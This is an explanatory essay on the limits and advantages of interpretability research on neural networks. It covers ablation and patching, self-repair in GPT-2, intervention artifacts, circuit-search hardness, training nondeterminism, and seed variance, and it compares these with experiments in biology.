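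A hypothetical head outputs a single number, which averages 5 over many texts and is 7 for the current prompt. Zero ablation replaces the 7 with 0 to test whether the model behaves the same when the head contributes nothing. But 0 may be a very unusual value for this head, and later layers may depend on receiving something near 5 whatever the text is. Mean ablation replaces the 7 with 5, which keeps the head's usual contribution and tests whether the model needs what the head adds for this particular prompt.

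Activation patching replaces a head's output on one prompt with its output on a second prompt, which the researcher chooses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. She then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart and checks whether the score for "Paris" rises. Repeating this for every component shows her which ones carry information about the landmark. It doesn't reveal the components that register that the text is in English, because both prompts are in English. To find the components that deal with language instead of the landmark, she can take the saved activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

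The choice of prompts therefore determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between a prompt about which country Angela Merkel leads and one about which country Joe Biden leads. This misses any component that establishes that the answer should be a country, since both prompts call for one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different ways of altering the prompt and measuring the effect can also lead to different interpretations of the same model.

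### Two heads that do the same job

Ablating components one at a time works badly when two of them do the same job. If a model gives the right answer as long as at least one of two heads is working, ablating either head alone won't show that it contributes.

| Heads removed | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Right |
| A | Right |
| B | Right |
| A and B | Wrong |

If two attention heads can each compensate for the loss of the other, a researcher who removes one head at a time will conclude that neither matters. To discover her mistake by removing heads, she has to test pairs. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Suppose she could run a hundred tests a second. Testing every pair would take an hour and a half, every triple three weeks, and every group of four 14 years. If each test were a thousand times faster, she could test every group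 only about one head larger in the same time.

She can sometimes avoid the search by patching in the other direction, starting with a run that fails and restoring one head at a time. Restoring either A or B brings back the right answer, so a single test is enough to find each head. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this direction for redundant components, and recommend breaking a working run when the behaviour needs all of its components at once.

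Removing or restoring heads one at a time can miss every head that matters when a circuit combines heads that can substitute for each other with heads that are needed together. Suppose the correct answer requires head A or B, and also head C or D. Removing any one head leaves the answer right, and restoring any one head to a run where all four have failed leaves it wrong.

### Self-repair

One of the first circuits described in a language model has this kind of redundancy. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Three heads, known as name movers, do most of the copying of the name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the score for the right name normally exceeds the score for the wrong one by 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make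 up for most of the loss. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Researchers found GPT-2 small's backup heads in 2022 without searching through its roughly nine quadrillion possible groups of eleven heads. They removed the main heads, which they had already identified, and looked at what changed. Gong and colleagues made this into a general method, which measures the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them gone, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. The method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score based on the intact model alone. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that mattered about as much to the model's behaviour,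 the figure fell to about 40 percent, so the method depends on already knowing the main heads.

McGrath and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output for other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the right answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Some later layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

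One explanation had been dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as the general cause, because their model compensated for disabled parts even though it had been trained without dropout.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several families of models and looked for self-repair, using ordinary text instead of selected prompts. They compared a head's direct contribution to the score of the next word with how much the score fell when the head was removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, later components have made up 0.3. They found self-repair widely in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes removing a head improved the prediction.

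Rescaling causes part of the effect, independently of any backups. A transformer rescales its running total to a standard size before it calculates the final scores. If removing a head shrinks the total from 10 to 8, rescaling makes everything that remains 25 percent larger, including the rest of the score for the right word. Rushing and Nanda attributed up to about 30 percent of self-repair to this on average, though they considered the figure rough. They thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

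Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think it does have one. They studied how four models judge statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Instead of just deleting this signal, Ahmad and colleagues turned it down in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to a complete reversal (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict. For most components, the contribution E followed a straight line:

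E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is what the component contributes when the signal is zero, and γ is a fixed number that measures how strongly the signal affects it. Take an invented neuron with own = 1 and γ = −3. In the intact model it contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which pushes the model away from the right verdict. When the signal is removed, it contributes +1. The neuron follows the same rule in both cases, but someone who compares only the intact and ablated models will think it has started compensating for the lost signal. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Of the 81 components they examined downstream of the signal, 68 fit the linear rule, and 52 of those were counterweights. They could also partly predict the size of γ from the weights alone.

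On this view, zero ablation and mean ablation remove different amounts of the signal from different prompts, which might account for some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. The evidence comes mainly from one task, with a smaller test on the name-moving circuit. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights pointed to words for truth or falsity, and they claim a linear relationship only for signals within the normal range.

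Self-repair is a puzzle about a fully observable system. Researchers described backup heads in 2022 and could intervene on GPT-2 small as often as they liked from then on. A unified account of the mechanism appeared in October 2026 and is too new to count as accepted. Its main advance came from testing intermediate strengths of the signal, an experiment that would have been just as easy to run in 2022.

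Some circuits have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for backups to the circuits that distinguish living things from lifeless ones. The researchers removed the known circuit from each of four models, ran the same search again, and found almost nothing. They note that the search could have missed a backup spread over a very large number of connections.

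### Pushing a network where it never goes

Self-repair makes an important component look unimportant. An intervention can also make an unimportant component look important, by putting the network into a state that no input would produce. Training never covered such states, so the network's behavior in them may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show with a simple case that even swapping one natural value for another can do this. Suppose a pair of activations always stays within a circle of radius r. One input produces the point (r, 0) and another produces (0, r), both on the edge of the circle. A researcher who keeps the first number from one input and takes the second from the other gets (r, r). This point lies at a distance of

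√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

from the centre, well outside the circle, although each number is perfectly normal by itself. Grant and colleagues also measured the activations that three popular intervention techniques produce in real models, and all three departed from the natural range.

Altered activations that differ from natural ones are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if they set off a pathway that is normally inactive. That pathway might produce the output the researcher predicted, leading her to conclude wrongly that the network uses the mechanism she proposed. Grant and colleagues built small artificial examples in which this happens, but they don't claim that published findings are wrong for this reason. They also adapted a training method that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones. Researchers can check how unnatural an intervention on a network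 was by measuring the network's full range of normal states, which biologists can seldom do for the systems they study.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

When searching all groups of components takes too long, a cleverer algorithm may not help. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* proves that some basic searches for circuits are infeasible even if an approximate answer will do. It describes as folklore the belief that "full observability and perturbability" offer a shortcut to understanding.

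In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) analyzed many versions of the problem for a simple type of network. Finding the smallest circuit that performs a task is NP-hard, and so are many questions about the best component to ablate or patch. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-hard problems that avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Faster hardware helps only a little, as it did with groups of heads.

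These results concern the worst case, which includes networks that no training run would ever produce. Trained networks may be much easier, and people solve NP-hard scheduling problems every day with methods that usually work. Adolfi and colleagues also show that a less demanding goal is easy to reach: finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which has to contain at least one component it cannot do without. A researcher could put 1,024 components in a list and remove more and more of them from the top. The behaviour survives when she removes none and fails when she removes all, so some single removal in between must break it. By halving the interval each time, she can find such a removal in ten tests. But the circuit left just before that removal may contain hundreds of components that contribute nothing.

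Practical methods have to use approximations, and their results can be unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that the circuit a method finds for a concept can change substantially when someone replaces the examples with others that have the same meaning.

A neuroscientist with perfect access to a brain would face the same kind of search, so none of this gives natural systems an advantage. The hardness results count against the strong form of the claim, that unlimited intervention makes explanation ten or a hundred times faster, but not against the weak form.

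### Broken genes and flashes of light

Geneticists have been ablating parts of living things for decades, and they have found redundancy too. Zebrafish embryos develop severe blood vessel defects when researchers briefly suppress a gene called *egfl7*. But most fish that inherit a broken version of the gene develop normally, because their cells produce more of some related proteins. Biologists reported this in 2015, and by 2019 they had studied several other genes and traced the trigger for this kind of compensation to the decay of the faulty RNA that a broken gene produces.

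That took about four years, roughly the time between the discovery of the first backup heads and the proposal by Ahmad and colleagues. But the comparison makes biology look faster than it was, because healthy mice with missing genes had puzzled geneticists since the 1990s. The two kinds of compensation also differ. The fish's cells change what they produce, whereas a network's weights stay the same during an ablation. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, even the rule that each counterweight follows stays the same.

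Full access to a system lets researchers run far more experiments. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and geneticists spent well over a decade building more than 23 million double mutants to find out which pairs of genes depend on each other. At a hundred tests a second, a researcher could remove as many pairs of components from a neural network in less than three days.

Optogenetics, the technique behind the worm atlas of Randi and colleagues, is the closest thing to changing an activation in a brain. Researchers give selected neurons a light-sensitive protein, then use flashes of light to switch them on or off within milliseconds. This works only on cells they can target genetically and illuminate, and they can't return the animal to exactly its earlier state to try a different intervention.

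Sudden interventions can mislead in brains as well. Rats lose a practised movement while researchers temporarily shut down part of the motor cortex, but they can recover the movement after permanent damage to the same region. The temporary shutdown presumably disturbs other regions that depend on normal input, which makes the region look more essential than it is. A researcher who suspects something similar in a network can try zero ablation, mean ablation and a dozen patches on the same model and prompt, and compare the results in one afternoon.

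### Experiments without experimenters

Another advantage of digital specimens, which Olah's 2021 list leaves out, is that AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks) can do the experiments. This requires no manual work, cages or microscope time. A thousand agents could each take a copy of the same network and ablate parts of it overnight, while mouse experiments would still be limited by the time it takes to work with live animals.

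Agents that only run experiments would add little, because experiments on networks are already fast. Agents would shorten the explanation lag much more if they could also find the right concepts and judge whether a result means anything.

At a hundred tests a second, an agent studying self-repair could remove each of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small in under two minutes. To discover counterweights, it would also have to think of turning a signal down in steps.

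Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated failures in AI models. Mitigation is a good target for an agent because the agent can measure its progress by counting how often the failure still occurs after each change it tries. There is no such count for an explanation, and Méloux and colleagues found with XOR that thousands of incompatible explanations can get a perfect score on the usual tests.

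People have often solved problems long before they could explain the solutions. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice against scurvy in 1795, well over a century before chemists identified vitamin C. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less of the vitamin, and scurvy returned on polar expeditions. Nobody knew which property of lemons prevented scurvy, so nobody could tell that limes were a poor substitute.

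The same can happen with the mole-rating network that gave higher scores to photographs with rulers in them. An agent might add thousands of pictures of harmless moles next to rulers to the training data and find that rulers no longer raise the score. The researcher who traced the weights knows the forty neurons respond to evenly spaced parallel lines. She can predict that a comb would raise the score too, and would check for combs before calling the network fixed.

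## Exact reruns

Suppose the researcher with the mole network adds a comb to a photograph and the score for "malignant" rises from 0.62 to 0.71. She can attribute the rise to the comb only if the photograph without it would have scored 0.62 again. She can check by running the network on the original photograph a second time, which normally gives the same score to the last digit. A neuroscientist who shows a monkey the same picture twice gets two different responses from the same cell, and has to average over many showings to detect a small effect.

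Repeating a run exactly can also mean repeating the whole training run. If the researcher retrains the mole network with the same seed, data and software, she should get the same weights. That tells her nothing new about the finished network, but she can save checkpoints that nobody saved the first time and find out when the forty neurons began to respond to rulers. If she retrains it with one thing changed, for example with the rulers painted out, she can find out whether the outcome depended on that thing. Rerunning a finished model helps mainly with location and mechanism, while retraining with a change helps with origin.

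### Sums that depend on their order

Repetition isn't automatically exact, because computers round. They store most of the numbers in a network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The order of an addition can then change its result:

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0

In the second line, the computer first has to store −10²⁰ + 1. This number has 20 digits and a common format has room for about 16, so the computer rounds it to −10²⁰ and the 1 disappears. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with eight numbers that should add up to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all tiny.

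A single activation can be the sum of thousands of products, and the chips that run neural networks often split such sums among many processors. If each processor adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which one finishes first. Language models can answer the same question differently even when they always pick the most probable next word. Thinking Machines found that the processors' finishing order is not the cause, though many people had blamed it, because running a trained model doesn't normally involve sums whose order depends on timing. When the company multiplied the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times on one chip, it got identical results every time.

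Reruns can give different answers mainly because a server handles several requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for large and small batches. The answer one person gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

Thinking Machines gave Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all thousand answers were identical.

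The rewritten software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, a thousand short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The engineers had not put much work into speed, so the slowdown may shrink.

A wrong explanation of this software's behaviour circulated even though people had specified the software line by line. Anyone with a suitable chip could have cast doubt on that explanation with a few lines of code. Researchers who run their own copy of a model already get exact repeats when they keep the hardware, software and batch the same, but those who study a closed model through its developer's server usually don't.

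### One bit in one weight

Retraining is harder to repeat exactly. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a rounding difference can grow over thousands of steps.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much it grows. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories. For each source of randomness, they did 100 runs, varying only that source. The sources included the starting weights, the order of the data and rounding differences from the chip's software library. The trained networks were all about 90 percent accurate, but whichever source varied, two networks gave different labels to 10 to 11 percent of the test pictures. Up to half of one network's mistakes were therefore on pictures that the other labelled correctly.

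Summers and Dinneen then removed all the randomness and changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 after three. Both networks ended up about 90 percent accurate. Over many runs, however, changes this small produced nearly as much variation among the finished networks as all the random sources combined. Researchers can switch off the library's rounding differences, but this reduces speed by roughly 15 percent.

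Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, looked at when during training a run is this sensitive. They trained a similar network partway, copied it, altered one copy slightly and trained both to the end on the same data in the same order. To compare the two finished networks, they blended their weights in different proportions. If A and B are the two sets of weights, L is the error and α runs from 0 to 1, the barrier between them is the largest value of

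L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B)

If the networks are close variants of one solution, every blend works about as well as the originals, so the barrier is near zero. If each network has an error of 0.13 but the halfway blend has an error of 1.13, the barrier is at least 1.

Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same change had much less effect after about 125 of the 25,000 steps (0.5 percent), and halfway through training only very large changes had any effect. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's didn't lower the barriers, so the two networks probably differ in what they compute and not just in how their neurons are arranged. A wider, shallower network and a gentler start to training made the runs more stable, but even both together didn't remove the sensitivity to changes at the start.

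Summers and Dinneen had found that the start of training was not especially sensitive. Their finished networks varied nearly as much when the randomness began after 50 of 500 passes through the data as when it began at the start. This is probably compatible with Kwok and colleagues' finding, because Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end of the run, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else the same. More training also doesn't always make a network more stable. When Kwok and colleagues trained language models further on narrower tasks, copies that had completed more of their original training sometimes diverged more.

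### One history or many

Repeating a training run exactly also repeats every accident of the random seed, so the researcher can't tell which features of the network would have appeared with a different seed. One run may be enough to explain why the hospital's network gives high scores to photographs with rulers, but she needs runs with many seeds to explain why networks trained on such photographs tend to do this.

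She also needs many seeds to learn much from changing something and retraining. Suppose the ruler effect comes from something else in the data and appears with half of all seeds, including the one used for the hospital's network. If she paints out the rulers and retrains once, there is an even chance that the effect will vanish and she will wrongly blame the rulers. Reusing the original seed doesn't prevent this mistake, because the altered photographs change the course of training. She has to train several networks with the rulers and several without, and compare how often the effect appears.

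Testing ten seeds is better than testing one, but it can still miss exceptions. If a quarter of all seeds lacked the effect, ten randomly chosen seeds would all show it about 6 percent of the time.

### Public checkpoints and seeds

Most researchers cannot afford to train many language models themselves, so some groups publish theirs for study. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of models trained on public text in the same order, with a record of exactly which text each checkpoint had been trained on. The family now has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, and 154 checkpoints per run. A researcher who finds that an ability appeared between two checkpoints can look up the text used for training between them. But the original release had only one run for each size.

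van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine more seeds for each of the five smallest sizes, which made fifty runs in all. The runs were very alike in overall accuracy and in the timing of their progress. Models of every size began to give better than random answers after about 1,000 steps. Only two runs stood out, both of the largest size, with 410 million weights, and both had sudden jumps in error during training.

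Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of models with different seeds, using a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On four-option questions where chance agreement is 25 percent, two models with this κ choose the same answer about 62 percent of the time. κ had peaked early, at about 0.7 near step 1,000.

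So whether one run is enough depends on the puzzle. Abilities seem to appear at much the same point in training from seed to seed, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) extends this kind of regularity to models with different designs and training texts. But the reason a particular model chose answer B may not apply to otherwise identical models trained from other seeds.

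### What another seed costs

Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the computing cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for estimating what a run costs:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The chip they assume can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. They put utilisation in the main part of training at 15 to 35 percent and the price at $1.50 to $3 an hour. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. With 300 billion tokens and the middle of both ranges, the formula gives these rough figures for the two public families:

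| Model | One run | Ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Largest in PolyPythias (410 million weights) | $1,900 | $19,000 |
| Largest in Pythia (12 billion weights) | $55,000 | $550,000 |
| Costliest training run to date | hundreds of millions of dollars | billions of dollars |

The last row is based on a July 2026 estimate by Poleg in *The price of the frontier*. Using data from the research institute Epoch AI, Poleg found that the cost of the most expensive run had grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. In an earlier study, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

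Ten seeds of a $500 million training run would cost $5 billion. According to Denain and Wu, that is about what OpenAI spent on all its research and development computing in 2024, and only about a tenth of it went on the final training of released models. The rest paid for other work, including experiments at various scales. Developers therefore retrain with changes mostly on models smaller than the ones they release, and have to hope the results carry over. PolyPythias gives them some reason to, because it found similar timing across model sizes, though its largest model is tiny by current standards.

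### Bacteria in the freezer

Biologists can rerun history too, if they work with the right organism. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, and biologists have kept them growing ever since in flasks with a little glucose. The flasks also contain plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. From time to time the biologists freeze samples of the bacteria, which they can later revive.

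After about 31,000 generations, or some 15 years, bacteria in one flask began to grow on citrate. The cause might have been a very rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or earlier mutations in that flask might have made the change possible. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by restarting evolution from bacteria frozen at different times. If the rare mutation alone were enough, citrate users should have appeared about equally often from every starting point. The restarts, from 270 samples, produced 17 new citrate-using mutants, all from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later, so the flask's history had made a difference.

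Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, worked out the mechanism by sequencing 29 samples. A mutation had duplicated a stretch of DNA, placing a gene for importing citrate under the control of a switch that works when oxygen is present. They built this arrangement into a bacterium that came from the same flask but couldn't use citrate, and it began to grow on citrate very weakly. The 1988 ancestor also grew only poorly on citrate when given many copies of the arrangement. They concluded that at least two earlier mutations had helped the trait evolve, but did not identify them.

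Researchers still dispute how citrate use originated. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, wrote that it was unclear why citrate use took so long to evolve and why only one of the twelve populations evolved it. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, continue to argue about how much the outcome depended on earlier history. Their laboratory had obtained citrate-using *E. coli* far sooner by selecting for the ability directly.

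Biologists can't set a seed, so every restart brings new random mutations. This didn't hinder work on the citrate question, because an exact replay would have produced citrate users at the same generation again without showing whether their appearance depended on what came before. The biologists needed to restart many times from saved starting points, which they could do. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, used the same approach to investigate why the bacteria that could not use citrate later died out in that flask.

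The third premise therefore separates engineered from natural systems less than it seems to. Exact repetition makes experiments on a finished network much cleaner than experiments on a brain. But finding out how a system originated requires many varied reruns, and Lenski had twelve populations from the beginning, while developers rarely train a frontier model more than once. Small networks are much faster to rerun, taking hours or days instead of years. Restarting evolution from frozen ancestors also works only for organisms that survive freezing and breed quickly, so nobody can rerun the evolution of the human eye this way.

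## Whether a trained network is designed or grown

If an engineer had designed the human eye, nobody would need fossils to explain its blind spot, because the engineer could say why the nerve fibres leave through the retina. According to the argument's fourth premise, neural networks have a similar advantage, because people set up the training run and could record it. But nobody decided what each part of the network is for, and some researchers think they cannot explain the parts without studying the training run.

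### What designers leave behind

The engineers who designed the 6502 chip specified what it should do for each instruction. They built it from modules with intended functions, such as the adder, and wrote manuals about them. Anyone puzzled by a transistor could also have asked the engineers why it was there. Without this existing knowledge of the chip, Jonas and Kording could not have known that their analyses had missed the adder.

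The people who train a network have the same kinds of knowledge about the training procedure, but hardly any about the weights it produces.

| What a designer can supply | For the training procedure | For the trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | The architecture, the error to reduce and the rule for adjusting weights | Only that the error should be low |
| Parts with intended functions | Layers and attention heads | No particular neuron or head has one |
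| Documentation | Code, and sometimes a list of the data | None |
| Someone to ask | The engineers who chose the procedure | Nobody |

The knowledge in the middle column helps. A transformer is designed so that only its attention heads can carry information between positions in a text. If the name "Mary" influences a prediction ten words later, a researcher therefore knows that at least one head was involved. But nobody decided that any of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would copy names, or which ones would.

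Knowing the error that training reduces helps less in explaining the network. A researcher can infer from it which outputs training favoured, but many different mechanisms could produce those outputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty of explaining finished models to standard training, which optimises for prediction and includes nothing that creates readable variables tied to what the model predicts.

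In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei describes AI systems as grown more than built, a phrase he credits to Olah. A gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis, but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same description in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted".

They draw different conclusions from it. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should build superhuman AI by such methods. Amodei would bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers will be able to diagnose problems in even very advanced models by looking inside them. He encourages neuroscientists to join the field because data are much easier to collect there. So people can agree that networks are grown and still disagree about how long it will take to explain them.

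### A circuit that nobody designed

Amodei calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a small precedent, an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson made without designing it.

Thompson used a chip whose wiring a computer can change. It has a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each of which can perform a simple logical operation and pass signals to its four neighbours. He used only a 10 × 10 corner, where 1,800 bits determined what the cells did. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. This would be trivial with a clock to time the cycles, but he provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of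 a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones' cycles, and many people thought the task could not be done.

A computer program started with fifty random settings of the 1,800 bits. It loaded each onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the setting by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. It copied the best setting unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 mostly from high scorers, with two or three random changes in each. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant voltage whichever tone was played. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit made no visible errors. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

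He then had to find out how his own circuit worked. He ablated cells by holding them at constant values and found that only 32 of the 100 affected the result. Several of those 32 had no connection through which they could influence the output. Holding some of these constant did only slight damage, but holding one constant severely disrupted the circuit, even though its own output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The chip's designers meant the cells to do logic, but the program scored only the output voltage, so it kept any physical effect that raised the score. The circuit's behaviour also changed with temperature, which Thompson tested with a 60-watt bulb and by opening the laboratory windows.

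By 1999 Thompson and a colleague had explained most of the circuit. They found that the circuit is completely static during each pulse of the tone, and that its output changes only when the pulse ends. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ends, the output depends on how long the pulse lasted.

The two researchers found an important clue in an ancestor of the circuit, the first in the evolutionary run to respond to the tones at all. That ancestor's output oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. They found similar oscillations in one part of the final circuit, and worked out how two other parts turn them into a steady voltage. The mysterious cells lie along the paths of these signals and affect their timing. But the researchers never established what keeps track of the pulse's length while the circuit is static. They guessed that charge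 slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the silicon. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

They had located the relevant cells by the time of the original paper and explained much of the mechanism within about three years, but not its core. This is good evidence that people can make a device from parts they understand and still have to study it like a natural object. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly researchers should explain neural networks, because the circuit was not fully observable. Measuring an internal signal sometimes changed or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, and the unexplained effect probably depended on a physical property that no one could measure directly. A neural network has no such hidden property, since its weights and input determine its output on any chip, apart from rounding.

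### Leftovers from training

Thompson and his colleague looked at an ancestor because they were stuck. Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist who studies how language models change during training, thinks researchers should routinely look at a network's earlier stages. She argued for this in her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). For centuries, Europeans believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was a gracious host, and the belief was hard to correct without considering how cuckoos evolved. Saphra thinks researchers who look only at a finished network can easily make similar mistakes about its parts.

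A part of a trained network may have lost its original function, as the human tailbone has. It may be a side effect of training that never had a function. Or it may have been necessary earlier, while other parts were developing, as light-sensitive cells were before complex eyes could evolve. Someone studying the finished network could mistake any of these for an important component.

Saphra gave an example in the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Networks that classify images often contain neurons that respond strongly to only one category, such as cats. When researchers intervened during training to prevent these selective neurons from developing, the networks performed better, even though the neurons seem obviously necessary for recognising cats.

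Removing the cat neurons from a finished network might not have revealed this. By the end of training, other parts may depend on them, so removing them could do damage even if the network would have been better off without them from the start. Saphra likewise argues that a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French may simply interact strongly with the rest of the model. She would be more confident that a structure is responsible for an ability if the two appeared at the same time in training. In one kind of language model, she and her colleagues saw a particular structure develop and the model's grasp of difficult grammar improve immediately afterwards.

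Saphra says most research asks how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. In the grades of explanation, hers is a question about origin. But her examples also show that a mistake about origin can lead to a mistake about mechanism. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors (2026)* describes features that make little sense as parts of a method for predicting the next word. They are easier to understand if one asks which errors training was correcting as they formed. A transformer also uses its activations at one word to predict later words, so training can produce a feature there that doesn't help predict the very next word.

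Saphra doesn't claim that every explanation requires a model's training history. She accepts that researchers can establish from a finished model that a neuron responds to a certain property, and that watching training can't replace intervening. The selective neurons support the point about intervening, since the evidence against them came from an experiment rather than from a record of training.

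*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, criticises developers for usually trying to correct unwanted behaviour after training instead of asking why it developed. In 2015 Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas. Google eventually disabled the program's recognition of primates, and more than a decade later it still couldn't recognise gorillas. Google had access to the weights, data and training procedure all along, but access helps only if somebody uses it to look for the cause.

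### A history that can be recorded

A defender of the fourth premise has a good reply. A network has a history, but people can record all of it, including the data, the seed and every intermediate state. Saving the largest Pythia model after each of its 143,000 training steps would take about 3.4 million gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which a data centre could store. Nobody needs to save every step, because an exact rerun from the nearest checkpoint recreates any of them.

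Researchers have begun to study training through checkpoints, which are snapshots of a network saved as it trains. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, public checkpoints have made it possible to study training systematically. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) tracked features across checkpoints and found that most begin to form around one point in training, while more complex ones appear later.

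Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, asked whether a feature's history reveals something that the finished model does not. They studied two Pythia models at seven checkpoints, each time using a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a short list of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable patterns in the text. They matched features from one checkpoint to the next when the features responded to the same words.

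About fifty features in each model stayed stable through most of training. In the smaller model, 73 percent of them were present after 1,000 steps, when the model still predicted text badly. Stecher and colleagues then ablated groups of features in the finished models and measured how much prediction error rose. The smaller model's error is normally about 2.9.

| Features removed | Rise in error, smaller model | Rise in error, larger model |
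|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting features | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Features equally broad at the end, but less stable | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow features | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The long-lasting features mattered most in both models, although in the smaller one the margins of error for the first two groups overlap. Removing features one at a time had not revealed the difference. But Stecher and colleagues removed features only from the finished model, so someone without checkpoints could have removed the same fifty and got the same result. The researchers used the training history to choose those fifty, out of more possible groups than anyone could test.

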